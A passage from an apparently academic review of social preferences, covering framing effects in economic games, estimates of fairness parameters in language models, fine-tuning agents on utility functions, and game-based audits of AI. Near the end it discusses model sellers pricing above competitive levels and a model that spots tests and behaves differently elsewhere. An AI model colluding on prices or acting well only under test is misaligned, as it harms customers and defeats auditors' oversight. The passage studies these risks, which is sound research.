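| **Give** | 0.33 | 0 | 3.00 |
| **Donate** | 0.36 | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| **Demand** | −0.34 | −0.25 | 3.50 |
| **Take** | −0.32 | 0 | 3.50 |
| **Steal** | −0.49 | −0.50 | 5.00 |

SentiWordNet gave "give" and "take" the same score, although people saw them very differently. GPT-4 did better, and gave its highest score to the verb that produced the most generosity. But it scored "boost" and "donate" identically, although significantly more dictators gave when the word was "donate" than when it was "boost".

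The GPT-4 scores come from the 2024 meta-analysis by Capraro and colleagues, which covers 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles. They asked the model how positive an average person would find keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. From these scores they calculated an index:

ΔS = S(half) − S(nothing) if giving everything sounds no better than giving half,

ΔS = [S(all) + S(half)]/2 − S(nothing) otherwise.

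In the first case, giving everything costs the dictator more than giving half and sounds no better, so the index excludes that option. Within studies, each additional point on the index went with an increase of about 8 percentage points in prosocial behaviour (95% interval 4 to 13). The result held up under different versions of the question put to the model. By this estimate, changing "boost" to "steal" should raise giving by 20 points, close to the actual 24. The estimate was partly based on that experiment, however, so the match does not show how well it would predict a new case.

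In their 2023 study, Capraro and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to predict behaviour directly, for 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. In the 94 standard games it expected dictators to give 42.4% of the money, when they actually gave 30.6%. Someone who ignored the instructions and always guessed Engel's average of 28.3% would have missed the overall average by only 2 points. For 41 of the games, the full distribution of choices was available:

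| | Gave nothing | Gave half | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4's prediction** | 22.3% | 15.7% | 21.6% |
| **Actual** | 34.7% | 25.9% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 was better at predicting the direction of changes. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give when they could also take. It predicted that 36.8% would "boost" the recipient and that 55% would decline to "steal". Both figures are far too high, but the 18-point difference between them is fairly close to the real one. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between articles published before and after its training data ended in 2021, which suggests it was not simply reproducing published results. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these errors show little about how well current models would do.

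### The claim of a paradigm shift

Capraro and colleagues conclude in their review that behavioural economics is "in the midst of a paradigm shift toward language-based preferences". Capraro (2026) repeats the claim in *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable* and argues that language is part of how people make decisions, not noise that experimenters should remove with neutral instructions.

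Wording changes choices in several games, and no utility function that depends only on payoffs can explain why "steal" makes dictators more generous than "boost". But a framing effect is not always evidence of a language-based preference. The Community Game result seems to come mostly from players' beliefs, which standard game theory already includes. Norm-dependent utility can explain the dictator and trade-off results if researchers measure the norm separately for each wording. Language-based utility is more general than either explanation, but it is also easier to fit to any result, because each new description can have its own utility value.

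According to the review, no econometric study had yet measured how much language-based models explain. The meta-analysis of sentiment scores was a first step, but it fitted an association to existing experiments and did not predict new ones. *The Economics of Language* (Capraro, 2026), according to its publisher, presents evidence that language models predict behaviour in economic games better than outcome-based models do. Outcome-based models are easy to outperform in games where only the wording changes, because they predict that a dictator's choice will stay the same.

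A harder test would be to fix the sentiment scores and their weight using one set of experiments, predict choices under new wording, and compare the errors with those of a model that uses people's own ratings of the norm. If the sentiment scores did no better, they could still be used to avoid running a survey, but there would be little reason to treat language as a separate kind of preference. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review that Capraro co-wrote, still lists the lack of well-developed theoretical models of framing effects as a gap in the field.

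## Social preferences measured in language models

Wording matters even more for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because text is their only information about the game. To test a model, a researcher describes a money game in a prompt, asks for a decision in a format that a program can read, and repeats the question in many separate conversations. The model isn't paid and couldn't use the money, so its "preference" is only a pattern in its answers, which a utility function may or may not describe well.

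Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show why the methods used for people carry over so easily. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, then draws one at random, with higher scores making a token more likely. If the only permitted answers are A and B, the probability of A is

1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)/temperature)),

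where the temperature is a setting that controls randomness. This is the logit formula used for people, with scores as utilities and 1/temperature as μ. If A scores 1 point more than B, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. Researchers have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read the scores of an open-weight model directly, because anyone can inspect its internal numbers.

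The match follows from arithmetic for any question, so it doesn't show that the scores behave like stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster tested whether they do using choices between investments, which reveal attitudes to risk rather than to other people. All 12 models were risk-averse, though the degree varied between developers. They ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one that was clearly worse. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two. These shifts affected choices only when the model was close to indifferent. Dictators who give less when they are also allowed to take show a similar inconsistency.

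Fifty answers from one model to the same prompt measure how much that model's answers vary, so they are not comparable to answers from fifty people. Even a very precise estimate from them may not hold when the prompt changes.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for imaginary sums of 10 to 10,000 dollars. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The opponent was either a person or another AI model. These are averages over all the versions, with the human figures from earlier sections for comparison:

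| Player | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 8% | 0.2% |
| **Gemma 3 (27B)** | 23% | 12% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B)** | 33% | 16% |
| **Llama 3.3 (70B)** | 44% | 10% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 62% | 47% |
| **Llama 3.2 (3B)** | 68% | 36% |
| **People** | 40% | 20–30% |

No proposer in the Fehr-Schmidt model offers more than half, because half is always accepted and a higher offer leaves her with less than the other player. Araujo and Uhlig at first called such offers by language models altruistic and suspected that training the models to be helpful had caused them. The models' explanations suggest a different reason. Mistral, for instance, advised one proposer to keep 1 dollar and give away 9 so that the other player would accept. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection. The offers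 are therefore not altruistic, although giving away 9 dollars is a poor way to manage that risk.

GPT-5 mini's low offers are not good evidence of selfishness either, because a player who cared only about money and knew how people behave would offer more. When the model advises a person playing against another person, it recommends offering only a few percent. If people reject anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, this advice costs the proposer about 92% of what she could have earned.

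Human offers barely change with the stakes, but four of the six models lowered their offers by 5 to 13 percentage points each time the stakes rose tenfold. The model's role could matter more. According to one of Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of 10 dollars when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. For four of the models, the stakes and the types of player together explained at least 84% of the variation in offers. The offers therefore follow regular patterns, but no single pair of α and β values could summarise them.

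Comparing ultimatum offers with dictator gifts helps separate generosity from fear of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, using the design of the high-stakes experiment in Northeast India. Only five models offered more when the other player could reject the offer. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and how the other four compared with people depended on the stakes. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that cooperation varies by developer and model generation.

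### Fitting α and β

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had ten open-weight models play a dictator game, and most gave close to half. They then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function with logit errors. The table shows five of their nine sets of estimates, converted from logarithms and rewritten in the notation used here, where β is the dislike of being ahead. The human values are the averages for dictator choices given earlier.

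| Player | β | α | β that fits equally well if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |
| **Phi 4** | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| **OLMo 2** | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| **People** | 0.39 | 0.27 | |

Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are, but the size of their estimates does not support this. Below an equal split, each extra dollar given away changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1, and above it by −(1 + 2α). In the logit formula, the choices therefore depend only on μ(2β − 1) and μ(1 + 2α), and these two quantities are not enough to determine three parameters. For example, β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and μ = 3.2 fit Phi 4's answers exactly as well as β = 0.71, α = 0 and μ = 14.8. Four of the five estimates of β in the table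 also exceed Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit of 1, but no model could throw money away in the experiment, so it could not test whether β is above that limit.

The results do show whether β is above or below one half. It is above one half for most of the models but below it for the average person. Scout and Maverick fall on opposite sides, although they come from the same developer and generation.

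Gemma 3 gave nothing in the basic game, which implies a β below one half, but Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a β of 0.54 and an α of 0.45 for a Gemma model in the ultimatum game. That α is odd because the model accepted any positive offer, while a Fehr-Schmidt player with the same α would reject offers below 24%. The paper also says a β larger than α reverses the human pattern, but most of the human estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected don't fit that pattern.

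### How much depends on the prompt

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested how far such results depend on details that should not matter. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each one ten times on each of eight models. They then varied the amount of money, its unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

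Most models usually split the money equally, and when they didn't, they tended to give away more than half. Qwen 2.5 was the main exception and kept more for itself. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always split equally, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both name the same currency. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give away a smaller share as the sum grows.

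Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference. The long ones that DeepSeek and xAI use for their own chatbots made several models markedly more generous, while Anthropic's had little effect. Some of the variation may be measurement error, because each model also had to convert its own free-text answers into numbers. All eight models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about which current models are stable. They do show that an estimate of β depends on the system prompt as well as the model.

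The role a prompt assigns can matter more than anything else in it. Cook and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% when it advised the dictator, but gave about 45% when it was the dictator. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended about 1% as an adviser, gave 44% when asked to act as "Player A", and gave only 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player. An adviser may reasonably put its client first, so part of the difference comes from the change of task. The gap between 44% and 16% is harder to justify, because the model is a player in both cases.

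### Agreeing on a just distribution

In a well-known experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students each had to agree on a principle for distributing income before learning which income class they would be in. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" about one's own position. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents that spoke in turn and then voted. The students earned real money according to the principle they chose, while the agents' payoffs were symbolic. These are the numbers of groups that agreed on each principle:

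| Groups | Highest minimum income | Highest average income | Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | Highest average with a limit on inequality | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| **AI agents, main comparison** | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| **Chinese models** | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| **US models** | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| **Agents working in English** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
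| **Agents working in Mandarin** | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| **Agents working in Spanish** | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main comparison, the agents favoured the same principle as the students and agreed on it more often. But 14 of the 33 groups built on Chinese models preferred to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with 4 of the 33 built on American ones. When the agents worked in Spanish, almost half the groups failed to agree, because the agents started with more varied views and kept them for longer. Testing only in English would therefore have suggested that AI groups reach consensus more easily than people, although they did so less easily in Spanish.

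### Separate choices and actual play

In dictator games and similar tests, a player makes a single choice and nobody responds to it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, asked whether the preferences inferred from such tests also explain how a model plays against someone else. They gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 15 tests, including the equality equivalence test and divisions at different prices of giving. The models also played three games of up to five rounds against a partner whose strategy was given in the prompt. The first was a public-goods game. In the second, players risked a loss unless they jointly contributed enough, and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

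If X is the model's own payoff, Y the partner's and E a benefit to the environment, the utility function is, up to scale,

U = θ₁[(1 − w)X + wY] − θ₂|X − Y| + θ₃E.

As in linear altruism, w is the weight on the partner's payoff relative to one's own. A low contribution may result from a low w or from the model's failure to look ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated these weights together with several kinds of error, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the last action and choosing at random.

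In the tests, all three models had a w of about one half, meaning they valued a gain equally whoever received it. In all three games, their w was close to zero, meaning they valued little besides their own gains. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player with a w of one half would always cooperate, and one with a w near zero would always defect. Poor planning cannot explain the whole gap, because even in the final round, with nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. Perhaps the models treat a question about dividing money as a question about fairness, and a game with numerical rules and a predictable partner as a problem to solve.

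The weight on inequality, θ₂, was close to zero in both settings. This counts somewhat against the view that models split money equally because of inequality aversion. Cook and colleagues always made a dollar given worth a dollar received, so they could not distinguish inequality aversion from a habit of choosing half. The later study varied the price of giving, and its models' choices seemed to favor a larger total payoff. However, the two studies used different models, so the models rather than the tests may explain the difference.

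Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, using 23 profiles such as pure self-interest or concern only for the environment. The fitted weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. But models told to care only about the environment had an average θ₃ of 0.42 in the shared-resource game, instead of 1. Weights fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the player followed its instructions perfectly. Each game and each profile had only one wording, so it is unclear whether these estimates would hold under the kind of changes that Einwiller and colleagues made.

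### Features behind generous choices

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity that leads a model to give money away. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that gave away 46% of the money in a dictator game. It gave 49% when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when described as selfish.

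Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under those two descriptions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break this activity down into simpler parts called "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the two descriptions, about 0.02% of the total. Some of these features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while others favoured "zero" and "minimal".

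To test whether these features affect giving or only correlate with it, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that are also active in step-by-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference in giving between the two prompts. Changing a similar number of features associated with quick, intuitive tasks reduced giving by 1.0 point, and changing randomly chosen features from the rest of the set reduced it by 0.6 points.

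Zhang and colleagues then combined the first two groups of features into a single direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity under a neutral prompt. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16% of its money, compared with 43% when they steered it toward generosity and 3% when they steered it the other way. The same intervention hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model name larger numbers.

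"Altruism" may be the wrong name for this direction. Pushing the model towards generosity also raised the minimum offer it would accept in the ultimatum game, whereas an altruist would accept any offer. A concern for equal shares fits both results better. The method also started from explicit instructions to be generous or selfish, so it may have found how the model follows such instructions, which may differ from what drives its choices without them.

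### A disposition or a remembered experiment

Dictator and ultimatum games appear in thousands of papers and textbooks, and language models learn from text of this kind. A model that splits the money equally may have a general tendency towards fairness, or it may be reproducing an answer associated with the game in its training text.

Some models clearly draw on the literature. Phi 4's explanation for giving 40% in the dictator game of Cook and colleagues was that offers of 40 to 50% are "commonly accepted". That finding comes from ultimatum games and is irrelevant here, because the dictator would have kept everything if the recipient had refused. Araujo and Uhlig, however, concluded from their models' explanations that copying published results played little or no role. Their evidence is weak because, as they warn, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer. Most of these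 models give about half, so they are not simply reproducing the 28% that human dictators give on average. If the offers reflect anything memorized, it is more likely the idea that an equal split is fair.

The most direct test of whether models are recognising the dictator game is to disguise it. Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a currency trade in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount, with the same payoffs for the trader. Offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Based on the models' reasoning, they suggest that the disguise worked partly because the models drew less on the literature. But it also removed the norm of sharing, because few people think a currency trader ought to share her position with an institutional buyer. A player who followed norms but had never heard of the dictator game might also offer nothing. Giving people the same disguised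 version would help separate these explanations. If people kept giving while the models stopped, recognition would be the better explanation. Another good test would be an unfamiliar story that is still clearly about sharing.

Changing the payoffs is also a useful test, because a memorized equal split should not respond to the price of giving. The newer models put equal weight on both players' payoffs, which suggests that they were doing more than repeating a memorized split. Prediction across games is weaker evidence than it seems, because Abels and colleagues tested it on models that had been told what to value, and the instruction may be what carried over.

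Changing a model's internal activity can separate the two explanations further. The effects that Zhang and colleagues found in other games do not do this conclusively, because those games are famous too. Cook and colleagues came closer. Using only the currency-trading version, they compared a model's internal activity when told to be "fair and equitable" with its activity when told to be "rationally optimizing". Adding the difference to the model's activity in the ordinary dictator game moved its gifts towards half or towards nothing, depending on the sign. When applied strongly enough, it made even Gemma 3 share. The models therefore seem to have a general representation of fair and selfish behaviour that does not depend on recognising a particular experiment. Whether they act fairly or selfishly by default still depends heavily on the prompt, so a single estimate of α, β or w does not describe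 a fixed trait of the model.

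## Designing artificial agents that follow social norms

Because a language model's generosity can change with the prompt, a designer who wants an artificial agent to treat people fairly has to build fairness in. She can write a social utility function into the reward that the agent learns to maximise. She can train an existing language model on the choices that score highest under such a function. Or she can have the agent learn norms from what a community approves of and punishes.

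### Inequity aversion as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earned the most. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties to this reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

The agents played two games in groups of five on a grid, earning a reward of 1 for each apple they ate. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops the apples from growing, so some agents have to leave the orchard to clean the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

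The original function compares final payoffs, but these agents earn their apples at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared fading totals:

eᵢ(t) = f eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t and f, which is below 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. An apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone is penalised again at each later step, for a total of up to β/(1 − f). If f were 0.95, a β of 0.05 would cancel the whole value of the apple. This is how a β far too low to matter in the running prisoner's dilemma can still change behaviour. The best results came with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

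| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Dislike of being ahead (β)** | Large improvement if all five agents have it | Small improvement |
| **Dislike of being behind (α)** | No improvement | Large improvement even if only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by cleaning, which helps apples grow for the others. Two of the five agents typically did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, agents that disliked being behind fined those that took too many apples. With α = 5, taking 50 from one richer agent can raise the fining agent's utility by 5 × 50/4 = 62.5, while imposing the fine lowers it by at most 6. The fines preserved the apples but destroyed a lot of reward.

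The penalties also helped the agents to learn. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so it is hard for a learning agent to connect the two. A penalty for being ahead of or behind the other agents arrives at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. In a one-shot game, inequity aversion changes a player's preferences, but here it also gives an early signal of a loss that even a selfish agent would benefit from avoiding.

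Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit, so the whole group needs to share this aversion. The designer also has to choose the right mix of agents for each game. Hughes and colleagues suggest letting such motives evolve instead of setting them by hand.

### Training a language model on a utility function

An agent built on a language model starts with the model's existing tendencies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that cooperated far more than people do and hardly responded to payoffs. Prompting it to be self-interested or Kantian changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond sensibly to incentives, so they fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples).

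Lu and colleagues made two versions, one self-interested and one *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5, which gives half the weight to what it would earn if everyone used its strategy. Each version learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example contained the payoffs, step-by-step reasoning and the best strategy under the chosen utility function. Beliefs about the other player came from the averages reported by van Leeuwen and Alger's participants: a 33% chance that a first mover cooperates, and a 28% chance that a second mover cooperates after cooperation, compared with 11% after defection. In 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which altruism or inequity aversion would lead to a different strategy.

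In one example, T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. A self-interested player always defects as second mover. As first mover, she believes the other player will cooperate with probability 0.28 if she cooperates and 0.11 if she defects. She therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so she cooperates. *Homo moralis* also cooperates as first mover, but as second mover she returns cooperation. Since she believes the first mover will cooperate with probability 0.33, this lowers her expected payoff by 0.33 × 9 = 3 points. If both players returned cooperation, however, each would earn 162 across the two roles instead of 124. With the same beliefs in the running dilemma, the self-interested player defects throughout, while *homo moralis* cooperates first and then copies the other player.

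The table shows how the two versions played, with the fitted β and κ below. The training target for β was zero in both versions, and the targets for κ were zero and 0.5 respectively.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | *Homo moralis* version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates as first mover** | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Returns cooperation** | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Cooperates after defection** | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
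| **Returns money in trust games** | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Accepts unequal ultimatum offers** | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| **β** | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| **κ** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the *homo moralis* version learned to adjust its cooperation to the payoffs. It returned cooperation every time in five of the six games, but only 32% of the time in the other, where T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10. In that game, a player would earn 100 across the two roles if everyone exploited cooperators, but only 90 if everyone cooperated, so *homo moralis* should defect.

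The self-interested version did worse even in the game it was trained on. It always cooperated as first mover, although in that game its stated beliefs implied an expected 27.5 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

The training carried over poorly to games other than the prisoner's dilemma. A self-interested player never returns money in a one-shot trust game, but the version of GPT-4o trained to be self-interested did so more than half the time. In one ultimatum game, the responder could accept 15 points or reject and get 10. Accepting is the better choice under both utility functions, but the two trained versions accepted 0% and 2% of the time. Before the training, GPT-4o had accepted 54% of these offers, and people accepted 81%.

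### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tried the models on a dilemma from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. A self-driving car must either swerve and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill many more pedestrians. GPT-4o and both fine-tuned versions always judged swerving to be the moral choice, as did about three quarters of people. They differed more when asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy each kind of car:

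| Type of car and fellow passenger | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | *Homo moralis* version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saves the most lives, family member** | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| **Saves the most lives, coworker** | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| **Protects passengers, family member** | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Protects passengers, coworker** | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the *homo moralis* version's answers as following a consistent rule that treats everyone alike, and the other version's answers as self-interest that responds to personal stakes. The second interpretation is hard to accept, because a self-interested buyer who will ride in the car should want one that protects its passengers, and this version had almost no interest in buying one. The *homo moralis* version answered much as GPT-4o had before any training.

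In the pricing test, two copies of a model sold competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, and seller i's demand was

qᵢ = 100 e^(8 − 4pᵢ)/(e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1).

In a single round, two profit-maximising sellers would each charge 1.47 and earn 44.6 between them. By colluding at 1.93, they could earn 67.5. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged the models to explore and noted that undercutting a rival raises sales. These are the average prices in the last 20 rounds:

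| | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Self-interested version** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **_Homo moralis_ version** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The *homo moralis* version was the best for customers, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such training could reduce collusion. But its utility function recommends the opposite. A seller who considers what she would earn if both sellers charged her price has a reason to charge more, because that profit is highest at the collusive price. If s is each seller's share of potential customers, two *homo moralis* sellers charge a price p that satisfies

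p − 1 = 1/[4(1 − (1 + κ)s)].

This function gives equilibrium prices of 1.47 at κ = 0 (the selfish case), about 1.71 at κ = 0.5 and 1.93 at κ = 1. The model's average prices of 1.64 and 1.44 are both below the values for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1, and the second is below even the selfish equilibrium. The model therefore did not learn to apply this function to a market. The result may still be useful, but each average comes from only three runs, and we cannot rely on the theory to predict what the model would do in a different market.

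### Auditing models with games

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose using the same games to inspect models before companies deploy them. Most safety tests examine one reply to one user, and a model that passes them may still collude when it sets prices in competition with another model. An accredited auditor would have the model play many versions of a game, varying the payoffs, roles and wording, then estimate its utility function and compare it with people's. Repeated pricing games would test for collusion, trust games for honesty with other people's money, and shared-resource games for overuse.

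A certificate would cover one model version with a particular system prompt, set of tools and task, and would lapse if any of these changed. Companies would not have to publish their code. If a developer had passed the tests and disclosed information about its training, courts could presume it was not negligent unless a claimant showed otherwise. A stricter regime would require insurance for high-impact systems, giving insurers a reason to demand audits.

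A company might train its model to recognise famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues reply that auditors can draw new payoffs and stories from an enormous range, and can detect a model that plays "fair" whatever the payoffs. They also want the law to treat deliberate test detection like the devices that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. Varying the games can catch a crude rule of always splitting equally, but it is less effective against a model that responds to payoffs convincingly in anything that looks like a test and behaves differently elsewhere.

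Auditors can misjudge even an honest model. An auditor who had seen only the self-interested version's replies in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never returned cooperation, would have wrongly expected it to keep the money in trust games. Estimates can also shift between analyses. Chen and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 version of the fine-tuning study, put GPT-4o's α at 0.18, close to the human 0.16, while the 2026 version puts it at 0.04. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers still had no established guidelines for designing economic experiments for language models. Chen and colleagues also recommend observing a model in a close simulation of its actual job, which would avoid some of these problems because it depends less on the fitted function being right.

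### Learning norms from sanctions

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argues that no designer can write down in advance everything an agent should do, because rules have gaps and communities change them. She wants agents to have normative competence, which is the ability to notice when others sanction behaviour, work out which action caused the sanction, and adjust. Sanctions include criticism, lost customers and exclusion as well as fines.

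The idea rests on a theory she developed with Barry Weingast. A community needs some shared way of classifying acts as acceptable or punishable, such as custom, a council or a court. If enough members punish the acts it classifies as punishable, even selfish members will comply. In the running dilemma, suppose onlookers impose a 10-dollar fine with probability q on anyone who exploits a cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 5 − 10q on average, so a selfish agent cooperates if q is at least 0.2. A competent agent estimates q from experience and from what others say.

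Competence alone would let the agent exploit people whenever nobody is watching. Hadfield therefore adds normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would go unpunished. The norm-dependent utility function described earlier has the same effect, because its weight φ does not depend on whether the agent is caught. But Hadfield's design takes the rating N(a) from the community at the time of the decision instead of fixing it during training.

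An agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it will do some harm while it learns. Hadfield proposes institutions that agents can consult, such as a citizens' panel that publishes standards and worked examples and answers queries about unclear cases. An agent choosing suppliers for a shop could ask whether to avoid a firm that has ignored a court order. She also wants agents to help sanction rule-breakers, because people would have less reason to behave well if they traded with machines that tolerated any behavior.

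In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented in May 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues studied how groups of language-model agents form their own norms. The agents fished from a shared lake without being told how their effort affected future catches. Each round, they chose how hard to fish and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They then saw how the others had fared, and proposed and voted on a rule in plain language. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

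In experiments with three of the models, Gupta and colleagues removed voting, learning from others' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27, or 38 if the agents started with selfish norms. Copying successful neighbours may spread overfishing, because the agent that takes the most is often the most successful in the short run.

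A norm of restraint could also be harmful. When fish were plentiful, some groups that had started with altruistic norms caught too little and starved. In these conditions, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit because they kept adjusting their target. Groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents settled on cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds. The norms at the end of a run depended more on the model than on whether the agents had started out altruistic or selfish.

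This is only indirect evidence about normative competence, because the agents made up their own rules and did not have to discover those of an existing human community. The comparison also kept punishment in place throughout, so it does not show how much punishment contributed. In a simulation that used simple rule-following programs instead of language models, cooperation faded quickly once punishment stopped.

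### What people expect of an AI acting for someone

An agent that follows a community's norms also needs to know whether the community applies the same norms to machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using Krupka and Weber's method, which pays raters for matching the most common rating. In their first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated every way of dividing 10 pounds in a dictator game. Half read that a person made the choice, and half read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

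Raters considered an equal split the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a language model made it. However, they rated every gift from nothing to 7 pounds lower when the language model chose it. On the scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.10 for giving nothing and about 0.20 for giving 4 or 5 pounds. For gifts of 8 pounds or more, the difference could be due to chance. Raters seem to object partly to delegating the decision at all, since they rated even an equal split lower when the model chose it.

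In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between rejections by a person and rejections by a language model acting for a person, whether the offer was low or high. People therefore seem willing to let a language model reject an unfair offer on someone's behalf, though the experiment could have missed a small difference. When a language model rather than a person made the offer, raters considered it more appropriate for a person to reject offers above half, but not offers of half or less.

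These ratings do not show how people would want an agent to divide their own money, since someone who thinks that machines should share equally may still prefer to own one that doesn't.

### From describing people to guiding machines

The models in the earlier sections describe what people do, which is not always what a machine should do. Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants returned cooperation 31% of the time, so a machine that copied them would exploit most of the people who trusted it. Chen and colleagues, who do not propose copying the average person, argue that expressing a designer's choice as a utility function lets citizens and courts inspect and dispute it. This is an advantage over a vague instruction to be fair, but the pricing results weaken it, because a published κ of 0.5 would have misled anyone who used it to predict the prices.

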